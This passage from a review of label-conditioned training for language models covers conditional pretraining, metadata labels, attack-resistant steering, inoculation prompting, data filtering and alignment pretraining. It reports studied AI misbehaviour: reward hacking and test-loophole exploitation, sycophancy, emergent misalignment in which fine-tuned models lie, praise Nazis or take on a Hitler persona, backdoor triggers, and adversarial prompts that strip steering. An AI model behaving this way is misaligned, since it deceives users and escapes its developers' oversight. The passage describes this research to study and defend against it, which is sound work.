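| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage weighting | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of ordinary pretraining in both columns. It was less successful on programming problems, where every alternative to ordinary pretraining reduced the model's ability. Filtering and both weighting methods equalled or beat conditional training on these problems. Only filtering caught up with the ordinary model, and it did so when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

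The team tested the models with prompts that another language model wrote to draw out unwanted text. That model wrote new prompts for ten rounds, using the most successful so far as examples. On offensive text and personal details, the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. However, the scores kept rising with each round, without levelling off.

Results on the worst individual prompts were less favourable. Among the examples in the paper, the most effective prompt for offensive text got an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. The conditional model did worse on personal details, producing more of them in response to a prompt containing five email addresses than the ordinary model did for any prompt listed in the paper. The labels had made such text rare, but the model could still produce it when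 the prompt contained a lot of it.

### Labels from the start or at the end

Developers usually pretrain on everything and correct the model afterwards through fine-tuning, a much shorter stage of training. Korbak and colleagues tested late correction by switching ordinary models to conditional training after half or nine tenths of the data. For personal details, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. Under hostile prompts, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

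Fine-tuning often uses less than 2% of the training data, so even a tenth is a large share. However, adding two new tokens to a trained model made it noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, a third of the shorter run, and this may explain some of the gap. The team also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left it out because the results were not competitive, so the study does not show how conditional training compares with a well-tuned version of that standard method.

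In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and labelled only the harmful passages in its training data. They used a classifier to rate each passage for harm, then inserted a warning tag at random positions in the harmful ones. The tag made up 5% of the sequence, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

There is no "good" token to supply, so at run time the program steers away from the warning tag instead. In this method, which Maini and colleagues call Safe Beam Search, the program keeps several candidate continuations and uses the language model itself to detect harmful text, by calculating the probability that the next token after each candidate would be the warning tag. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, keeps the most likely continuations from the rest, and repeats this at every token.

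The team measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. After safety fine-tuning, all the models refused almost every time. The team then trained them further on school maths problems, which are harmless but known to weaken safety training. After that, the ordinary model complied 38.8% of the time, and the model with the full method 8.4%.

The tags account for only part of this improvement. Maini and colleagues had also changed the training text, and they measured the effect of each change in turn. Rewriting moderately harmful passages as educational material reduced compliance to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding lessons on why the content is harmful reduced it to 20.0%. The tags and the search that avoids them would then account for about the last 12 points. Training on only the safest passages raised compliance to 43.8%.

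Compliance was about 30% when the team introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, and about 8% when the tag was present from the start. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' result. But the fine-tuned model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten passages and refusals, so the timing of the tag may not explain the whole difference.

### Labels after pretraining

Labelling a whole pretraining collection is expensive, and a developer who wants a different label has to start again. Several groups therefore trained models to use labels after pretraining. Quark (2022) repeatedly samples text from the model, sorts it by reward, gives each band of rewards its own token, and trains the model on the labelled text. Chain of Hindsight (2023) trains the model on worse and better answers to the same question, with a verbal comment on each. SteerLM (2023) trains the model on answers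 rated for several qualities, such as helpfulness and humour, and lets the user set a level for each.

The label can also be a number. The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* introduces software for this and notes that a user can request a higher reward than any seen in training, such as 2 when the highest was 1, as with a decision transformer's target return. With only "good" and "bad" tokens, a user cannot request anything better than "good". The post does not test whether requesting a higher reward works.

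A single number or token leaves out most of what a reviewer might say about an answer. A correct but long-winded answer and a concise one full of typing errors could both score 0.8. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the written feedback itself as the label.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters answered each maths problem eight times. Another model, GPT-5-nano, wrote feedback on one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. The first model was then trained to predict each answer from its feedback followed by the problem. A user can request a good answer by supplying favourable feedback in advance, such as a comment that the reasoning is clear and the conclusion correct.

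The model's answers depended on these labels. On one set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right when given favourable feedback and 17.1% with very negative feedback, while the original model got 63.8%. When the feedback mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of its answers contained code. The same comments barely changed the accuracy of a standard instruction-tuned model.

In a second stage, the model trains on its own answers, as in *Online Decision Transformer*. It answers new problems conditioned on favourable feedback, GPT-5-nano writes feedback on each answer, and this new feedback becomes the answer's label for training. Luo and colleagues compared the method with training the model to imitate only correct answers and with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

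| Training | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% |
| Written feedback, fixed answers | 28.8% |
| Cloning correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Cloning correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Written feedback, then practice | 38.7% |

With a fixed set of answers, filtering again does slightly better than labelling. With practice, labelling matches reinforcement learning, and its lead of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. The result also depends on the training schedule. It came from four updates per batch of new answers, and with one update per smaller batch the average was 35.3%. Cheaper feedback, written in the style of an ordinary user rather than a professional reviewer, lowered that average to 32.8%.

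GPT-5-nano eventually scored the labelled model's answers lower than the GRPO model's, even though the two models were equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. This evidence is indirect, because the GRPO model's answers could also have scored higher for being more clearly written.

Training a model on its own answers can go wrong if the label describes something the model can easily exaggerate. When the requested feedback praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise and trained on those answers, so its answers kept getting shorter. The team had to remove comments about length from the requests.

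Other recent work combines labels with reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. *RC-GRPO* (2026) addresses this problem in training models to use software tools over several turns. It gives the attempts in a group different reward tokens, which prompt the model for a high score in some attempts and a low score in others, so the scores are more likely to differ.

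Other methods use feedback labels only during training. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model answers, reads feedback and answers again. It then learns to give the improved answer without the feedback. *MulFeRL* (2026) describes a related method, SDPO, that needs no second answer. A copy of the model is given the feedback and assigns new probabilities to each token of the original answer, and the model without the feedback is trained to match them. These probabilities indicate which parts of the answer to change, which a single score for the whole answer does not.

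The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models which learn from full written critiques may learn to follow all critiques, including wrong ones.

### Labels for where a text came from

A label can help even if it doesn't indicate quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. This method, called MeCo, takes almost no extra work because web collections already record where each page came from.

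A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. MeCo therefore needed a third less data to reach the same score, though each figure comes from a single training run. The last stage was essential, because a model that had seen a domain in front of every document averaged only 50.3% when tested without one.

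When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together, rather than from the meaning of the domain name. The name matters more to the user, who can guess a suitable website but not a random string.

On questions of common knowledge, the MeCo model got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Invented addresses can also work. Addresses designed to suit each test, whether or not the site existed, raised the MeCo model's average to 57.2% but made almost no difference to the ordinary model. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made offensive output several times less likely than starting with no address.

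Training with labels may make a model perform worse when the user gives no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text with known hidden properties. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring these properties from a short prompt, but did as well with a longer one. A plausible reason is that the labels revealed the properties during training, so the models had less practice at inferring them.

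### Who controls the kind of text?

A model without a label always has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, argue that this makes ordinary models easy to manipulate. Their simplified example is a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Its prediction for the next word is an average over the two sources:

P(next | context) = P(next | context, Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | context) + P(next | context, Reddit) × P(Reddit | context)

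Suppose a slang word has a 1% chance of coming next in Wikipedia and a 20% chance in Reddit. If the context looks 90% likely to be from Wikipedia and 10% likely to be from Reddit, the model gives the word a probability of 2.9%. If someone adds a few chatty sentences that reverse those odds, the probability rises to 18.1%. Whoever writes the context controls how likely each source looks, and so controls which kind of text the model produces. The change could come from an attacker, or from a gradual shift in tone over a long conversation.

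If the model receives the source as an input, it predicts P(next | context, Wikipedia) directly, and the chatty sentences can't change the source. They can still affect the prediction, since a Wikipedia article may quote a Reddit post. In Korbak and colleagues' method, the label is a token in the text, so the text that follows can weaken its effect. Castillo and colleagues therefore give the label its own channel.

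### Describing the text to come

Mancelle-3B has two parts. A decoder reads and writes text like an ordinary language model, and a separate encoder of the same depth and width processes the labels. The decoder can read the encoder's output at each step, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the text cannot change how the labels are represented.

The labels describe the topic and style of each upcoming stretch of about 256 tokens. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Castillo and colleagues used one with 65,536 features, built for a small Gemma model from Google. They removed features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, grouped similar ones and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 labels, each with a short description.

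To label a stretch of text, the program runs only that stretch through the Gemma model, so that the features don't reflect the text before it. About 100 of the 844 labels typically apply. The encoder receives a random number of them, between 1 and 48, starting with the strongest. It also receives up to 48 labels that do not apply, marked as absent. Varying the numbers prevents the model from depending on a fixed amount of information.

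A label of this kind can be redundant. If a document has been about baking for three pages, the label "baking" adds little to the model's ability to predict what comes next. Castillo and colleagues show that a label can reduce the loss by at most the information it adds to the context about the next stretch of text. When that is close to zero, training does not push the model to use the label. This is probably why the decision transformer in Tanaka and colleagues' tests ignored its target return.

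The team therefore made the text harder to predict by cutting it at 15% of the boundaries between stretches and shuffling what followed. A page about baking might then continue with a page about telescopes, and the model can predict the change only from the label. At these cuts, the labels marked as absent are those that best fitted the original continuation, such as "baking" in this example.

At run time the next stretch of text does not exist yet, so the model has to supply the labels for it. During training, the model also learns to predict these labels at the end of each stretch. The program gives the labels with the highest and lowest predictions to the encoder. To steer the model, the user mixes the wanted labels into these predictions at every stretch.

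The user can derive the wanted labels from examples of text with and without a concept, or from a one-sentence description of it. In the second case, the program compares the sentence with the descriptions of the 844 labels and applies a learned correction. The correction raised the similarity between the resulting labels and the example-derived ones from 0.03 to 0.41.

### Steering under attack

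Castillo and colleagues asked models to work a given concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The closest comparison was Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, which they fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations as Mancelle. Mancelle expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with any of four standard steering methods. It expressed them about as strongly as two much more heavily trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, did with a simple instruction in the prompt, but its answers were of lower quality than theirs.

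The attacks appended text to the instruction to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent. In one attack, a language model proposed and refined this text. Qwen kept 26% of its concept score and SmolLM3 19%, while Mancelle kept 92% with labels from examples and 88% with labels from a description.

Mancelle was fine-tuned on steered conversations and those two models were not, which could explain some of this robustness. The team therefore fine-tuned two more versions of Pythia on steered conversations, one with an instruction in the prompt and one with a SteerLM-style list of Mancelle's labels. The table also includes a second attack, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the added text.

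| Model and form of request | Concept score kept, first attack | Steered concepts broken, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle, labels from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of labels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Fine-tuning protects Pythia well against the first attack but much less against the second. The gap between Mancelle and Pythia widens further when the attacker has access to the model's internals and can optimise the added input directly, without having to use real words. Under those conditions, Mancelle kept 81% of its score, and the two Pythia versions kept between 33% and 42%.

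Pythia also differs from Mancelle in its pretraining text, so the team ran a stricter comparison at a smaller scale. They trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary decoder with 399 million parameters on the same data. After the attacks, the small Mancelle's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model's was at most 0.83 with its most robust steering method. A smaller control, identical to Mancelle's decoder but without the encoder, gave similar results.

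These comparisons show that the whole method works, but not how much the separate encoder contributes, because the ordinary models had neither the encoder nor the labels during pretraining. A comparison with a model trained from the start with the same 844 labels in its text stream, as in Korbak and colleagues' method, would separate the encoder's effect from that of the labels.

The protection also has limits. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal activity weakens Mancelle's steering about as much as they weaken other methods. Where the user has not set a label, the model predicts one itself, and whoever writes the context can influence that prediction and so regain some control. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals.

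Mancelle scored slightly below the fine-tuned Pythia on most general tests, with 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The team attributes this to repeating the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times, which they did to limit the compute spent on labelling. With this repetition, labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget. If every token were new, labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

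## Does labelling bad examples keep bad behaviour out of ordinary use?

Users of Korbak and colleagues' model must supply the "good" token every time they want "good" text. Inoculation prompting uses a label only during training. The developer adds an instruction requesting an unwanted behaviour to examples of that behaviour, trains the model on them as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

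An inoculation instruction is also a different kind of label from a decision transformer's return-to-go. It describes a trait in words, is often the same in every example, and is not meant to be used again after training.

The method relies on generalisation, since the training data may contain no examples without the instruction. The developer hopes that in ordinary use the model will apply what was useful in the examples without showing the unwanted behaviour when the instruction is absent.

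### The same code with and without a request

Work on insecure code gave some grounds for this hope. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on code with unrequested security flaws. The model then lied, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

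A second dataset contained the same code, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues argued that a request accounts for the flaws without any bad intent on the assistant's part, so training on requested flaws pushes the model towards being an obliging assistant, not a malicious one as training on unrequested flaws does.

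### The first experiments

Two groups turned this into a general method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with harmless traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capitals. During training, they included an instruction to use one of the two traits. They then tested the model on other questions, with only a general instruction to be helpful and concise.

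| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral instruction learned both traits together. The other two models mostly kept only the trait that their instruction left out, although no training example showed either trait alone. The effect varied with the test prompt, and the share of answers in English capitals fell from 75% to 35% without the request to be concise.

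Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 using three datasets: the insecure code, reward hacks (ways of getting a high score that the designers did not intend), and answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model more likely to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When every training example included one short instruction describing the assistant as malicious, those answers almost disappeared in all three cases.

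The models kept their narrow habits when the instruction was removed after training. Those trained on insecure code still wrote it, perhaps because the instruction described malice rather than bad programming. A developer who also wants to prevent insecure code would need an instruction that describes it.

The controls suggest that the instruction's meaning matters. Neither a meaningless string nor an instruction worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of coding errors, prevented emergent misalignment. Small changes in wording also mattered more than one would expect. Calling the assistant malicious worked much better than calling it evil.

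The same approach weakened a planted backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches on bad behaviour. Half of the 12,000 training examples contained the trigger and insecure code. Instructing the model that the assistant misbehaves when it sees an unusual token largely prevented the trigger from working. The developer did not need to know the trigger or which examples contained it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, asked whether a model can still learn a useful skill from flawed examples. They fine-tuned models on four datasets that each taught both a skill and a fault.

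| Model | Skill | Fault | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Writing Python | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | Two of four instructions gave more correct programs than the model wrote before training |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Giving a higher rating whenever a review mentions ambience | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
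| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most instructions asserting that the user was right reduced the fault, at a small cost in skill |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Writing persuasive replies | Abusing the reader | Four of five instructions reduced abuse |

The Python result is the most striking, because every program in that training set was a hack. The model could still learn from them how to write valid code and follow the format. In the same test, all the inoculation instructions worked better than training normally and adding a safety instruction only when the model is used. Irrelevant instructions, such as one naming a programming language to avoid, did much worse.

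The sycophancy result is less secure. Changing one verb in an instruction removed most of its benefit. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the divisor test to block shortcuts and found that the method rarely led a model to correct the user. The paper points out that to correct the user, a model must reject the wrong answer and supply the right one. Examples in which the user is always right don't demonstrate this.

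### Why a stronger request leaves less behind

An instruction that already makes the untrained model misbehave leaves little for training to add. Wichers and colleagues express this in a simple formula. Let T* be how strongly the training data show a trait, and let T(s) be how strongly the model shows it before training when given the instruction s. Then:

change in ordinary use = k × (T* − T(s))

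The factor k measures how much of a change learned with the instruction carries over when the model is used without it. At k = 1, the whole change carries over.

Suppose 90% of the training answers flatter the user. Before training, the model flatters 10% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to. Training with the instruction raises the instructed rate by 20 points, from 70% to 90%. If k is 1, the ordinary rate also rises by 20 points, from 10% to 30%, whereas training without the instruction would raise it to 90%. An irrelevant instruction, which leaves the model flattering 10% of the time before training, would give no protection, and the ordinary rate would still rise to 90%.

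This suggests that a developer can choose an instruction without a training run for each candidate, by trying many on the model before training and keeping the one that brings out the fault most. Across four of their test cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out a fault before training and how well it suppressed the fault afterwards. The rule failed on Python for the Qwen 2 base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. None of the instructions produced any hacking before training, but some still suppressed it afterwards.

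The formula applies to wanted traits too. In a small test, the team trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers with an instruction asking for brevity. The model learned to be playful but did not learn to be brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be warm too, so the instruction had already brought out most of the empathy.

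A contributor to the project gave a related account in a forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. In that view, the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The original idea was that the instruction turns the bad behaviour into obedience. The first account implies that the instruction should be worded to produce extreme behaviour, and the second that it should be worded to make the behaviour acceptable.

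### How much comes from the change of prompt?

Some of the benefit may not depend on what the instruction asks for. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. The model has learned to show the trait when it sees the prompt, which is missing in ordinary use.

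This cannot be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant instructions used as controls did much worse in both 2025 papers. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that instructions describing the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo instructions did. Some protection remained even when the instruction was present during testing, which would not be expected if the effect simply depended on the prompt. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much each cause contributes, and thought this varies a great deal between setups.

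Dependence on a fixed prompt weakens good traits along with bad ones. Riché and Warncke found that varying the wording of the instruction sometimes brought the good trait back, but often brought back much of the bad one too.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

The bad examples in these experiments already existed, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own, and if a test has a loophole, training rewards whatever exploits it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used inoculation prompting in this setting. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training.

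The instruction reduced the broad misalignment that follows from hacking, but it does not necessarily reduce hacking during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows this difference with a number puzzle whose test file contains a loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt hinted at it, and almost never when the hint was removed. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and colleagues in which the method only partly protected against reward hacking.

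While a model is still exploring, an instruction that permits hacking can lead it to look for hacks it would not otherwise have tried. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this. The model first answers an ordinary prompt, and the training step then pairs that answer with a different prompt, such as one that asks for the misbehaviour. Azarbal and colleagues found that models trained this way exploited flawed scoring rules less, even though the rules had not been fixed.

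Tan and colleagues also ran the swap in the opposite direction and report that removing the explanatory context from training data increased reward hacking. The answers were the same, so the change in the prompts paired with them must have caused the increase.

Recontextualisation has its own drawback. In a forum post, Alex Mallen, one of Wichers' co-authors, classes it with training on fixed examples, because the model trains on answers it wrote under a different prompt. Training on fixed examples worked best with quite specific instructions, which require knowing in advance how the model will cheat. A general instruction works well when it is already present as the model writes its answers, as at Anthropic. A likely reason is that anything the model does under an instruction is behaviour the instruction can already bring out.

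### How the behaviour comes back

A model trained this way has still learned the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring emergent misalignment back fairly easily with a suitable system prompt (the instruction that comes before a conversation). Some of these prompts were harmless in themselves, and one was even an instruction to do the opposite of the fault in the training data.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the prompt included the inoculation instruction from training, the rate was close to 100%. Instructions that shared a few words with it, including one with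 the opposite meaning, also brought the persona back in many of the models.

The instruction made a large difference. With a different one, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only with prompts very close to the original. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these results as a range of possible outcomes.

The risk seems to be lower when a model trains on its own answers. The team asked GPT-4.1 for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction included. Under that instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment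 further but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's training probably includes both the model's own answers and written reasoning, so these experiments may overstate the risk there.

The problem also occurs without inoculation. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Training on 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code worked better, though the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the same prompt. Testing with only ordinary questions would miss the problem in all of these models.

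It would help to know in advance which prompts will bring out the bad behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice with an inoculation instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation instruction. Other prompts produced rates between these two, and their wording only imperfectly predicted the rate.

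The model's internal activity just before it began to answer predicted misalignment better than similarity of meaning between the prompts did. The closer this activity was to the model's average activity on the training examples, the more misaligned its answers were. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of meaning. For a second trait, writing in capitals, the correlation was at least 0.90 for internal similarity and slightly negative for similarity of meaning.

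Kwon and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, found in one family of models. Still, a developer with access to a model's internals could scan many harmless-looking prompts for those that put the model in its training state, and test those first.

### Attempts to narrow the triggers

The most direct remedy is to add the missing context to the data. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, consider datasets in which 95% of the examples mix a good trait with a bad one and 5% show only the good one. They keep the instruction on the mixed examples, give the clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeat the clean ones until they make up a quarter of the training data. The model is then also trained on how to respond when nobody asks for the bad trait.

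Across six combinations of model and trait, this reduced the bad trait under prompts that did not ask for it, and on average preserved more of the good trait than standard inoculation did. Repeating the same clean examples with the instruction still attached helped less, so repetition alone does not explain the benefit.

Mixed examples wrongly sorted as clean bring the bad trait into ordinary use, whereas giving clean examples the instruction by mistake has little effect. A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when quite sure of it. This is feasible because even a clean set of 1% was useful when repeated often enough.

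None of this stops someone who asks for the bad trait outright, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two additions. First, they replaced some of the bad answers under the instruction with clean ones, and the bad trait under the instruction fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Second, they designed the instruction to apply only when a password was present, and it had much less effect when the password was missing or wrong. A company could then delete the password from messages before they reach the model, but only if it controls how people use the model.

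Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a temporary adapter, a small set of extra weights trained only on examples of the bad trait. They attach this adapter to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the bad trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

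This left fewer and much weaker accidental triggers than an instruction did. It also works for behaviour that no instruction can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model did not know. The model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word during training. An inoculation instruction failed here because the model could not follow a request to use the cipher.

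The simplest adapter tended to lose more of the good trait than an instruction did. Variants that kept more of the good trait suppressed the bad one less and left more triggers. Across all nine setups, the margins of error are too wide to say how much adapters improve on the best older method.

Another approach is to label the bad examples with a new token, which has no everyday meaning that other prompts could resemble. Training must first give the token a meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in a context marked by a special token, and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

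The rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but no such documents. The rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. An ordinary inoculation instruction reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment about as much. Prompts resembling the training prompts still triggered the behaviour without the token, and the results did not replicate reliably in smaller and larger models of the same family.

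*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a related approach, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, did not inoculate a model against the misalignment that comes from reward hacking. Explaining a context to a model in documents seems to work less well than asking for the behaviour directly.

A developer can also keep using labels after training, as decision transformers do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses labels that describe the kind of evaluation behind the feedback. The model is meant to learn from them how its behaviour should change as the evaluation gets stricter. Even flawed feedback would then teach the model something about the desired behaviour that carries over to ordinary use. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

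### Leaving harmful text out

All these methods teach the model the unwanted behaviour and try to control when it appears. They defend against accidental generalisation but offer little protection against deliberate requests, and may even make these more effective. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave when told to. Someone who can fine-tune the model could bring out the behaviour even more easily, because the model has already learned it.

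This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post argues that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible defence only when people use a model through its developer's interface. The alternative is to leave the dangerous material out of training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They built a multi-stage filter to remove such text from the pretraining data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, they fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models were substantially resistant to this fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards, according to the paper, had struggled to withstand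 more than a few dozen steps.

Filtering also helps against deliberate requests, since a model cannot provide information it never learned. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues recommend filtering as one defence among several.

Filtering suits this case because the danger lies in specialised facts that a model is unlikely to work out. A disposition such as flattery or deceit is harder to filter out because a model can piece it together from ordinary text. The model may also handle it worse if it has never seen it discussed. In Maini and colleagues' Safety Pretraining experiments, training on only the safest passages made a model comply with more harmful requests.

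### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing training data with adding it as ways to shape a model's disposition. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model predicting how an AI assistant would act may draw on them and come to behave as they describe.

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the training data. One of these models got documents describing AI systems making bad choices in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents describing good choices.

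They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. Some scenarios had matching synthetic documents, while those drawn from textbooks had none.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
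| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The improvement was just as large on scenarios that had no documents, so the models were not simply remembering the documents. The bad examples had no effect beyond the scenarios they covered.

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect guessing more than a preference for misaligned actions. Choosing between two written options is also a much easier test than behaving well over a long task.

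The benefit lasted through ordinary later training. After the same fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Even the model trained on bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, which would be a reason not to filter out every bad example.

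Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

Good examples improve a model's default behaviour, but they do not make it safe to fine-tune on harmful data. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned two models that had been through alignment pretraining and one that had not, and produced emergent misalignment in all three at similar rates, between 6.6% and 7.3%. With a strong inoculation instruction in the fine-tuning data, the rates were between 0.2% and 0.3% in all three. The good examples in alignment pretraining gave no visible protection against emergent misalignment, but they did not interfere with inoculation, which reduced it.

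## Is imitating high scorers safer than maximising the score?

Adding documents about well-behaved AI seems to help because a model tends to act in line with its training data. In 2022, several researchers argued that the same tendency makes outcome-conditioned training safer than reinforcement learning.

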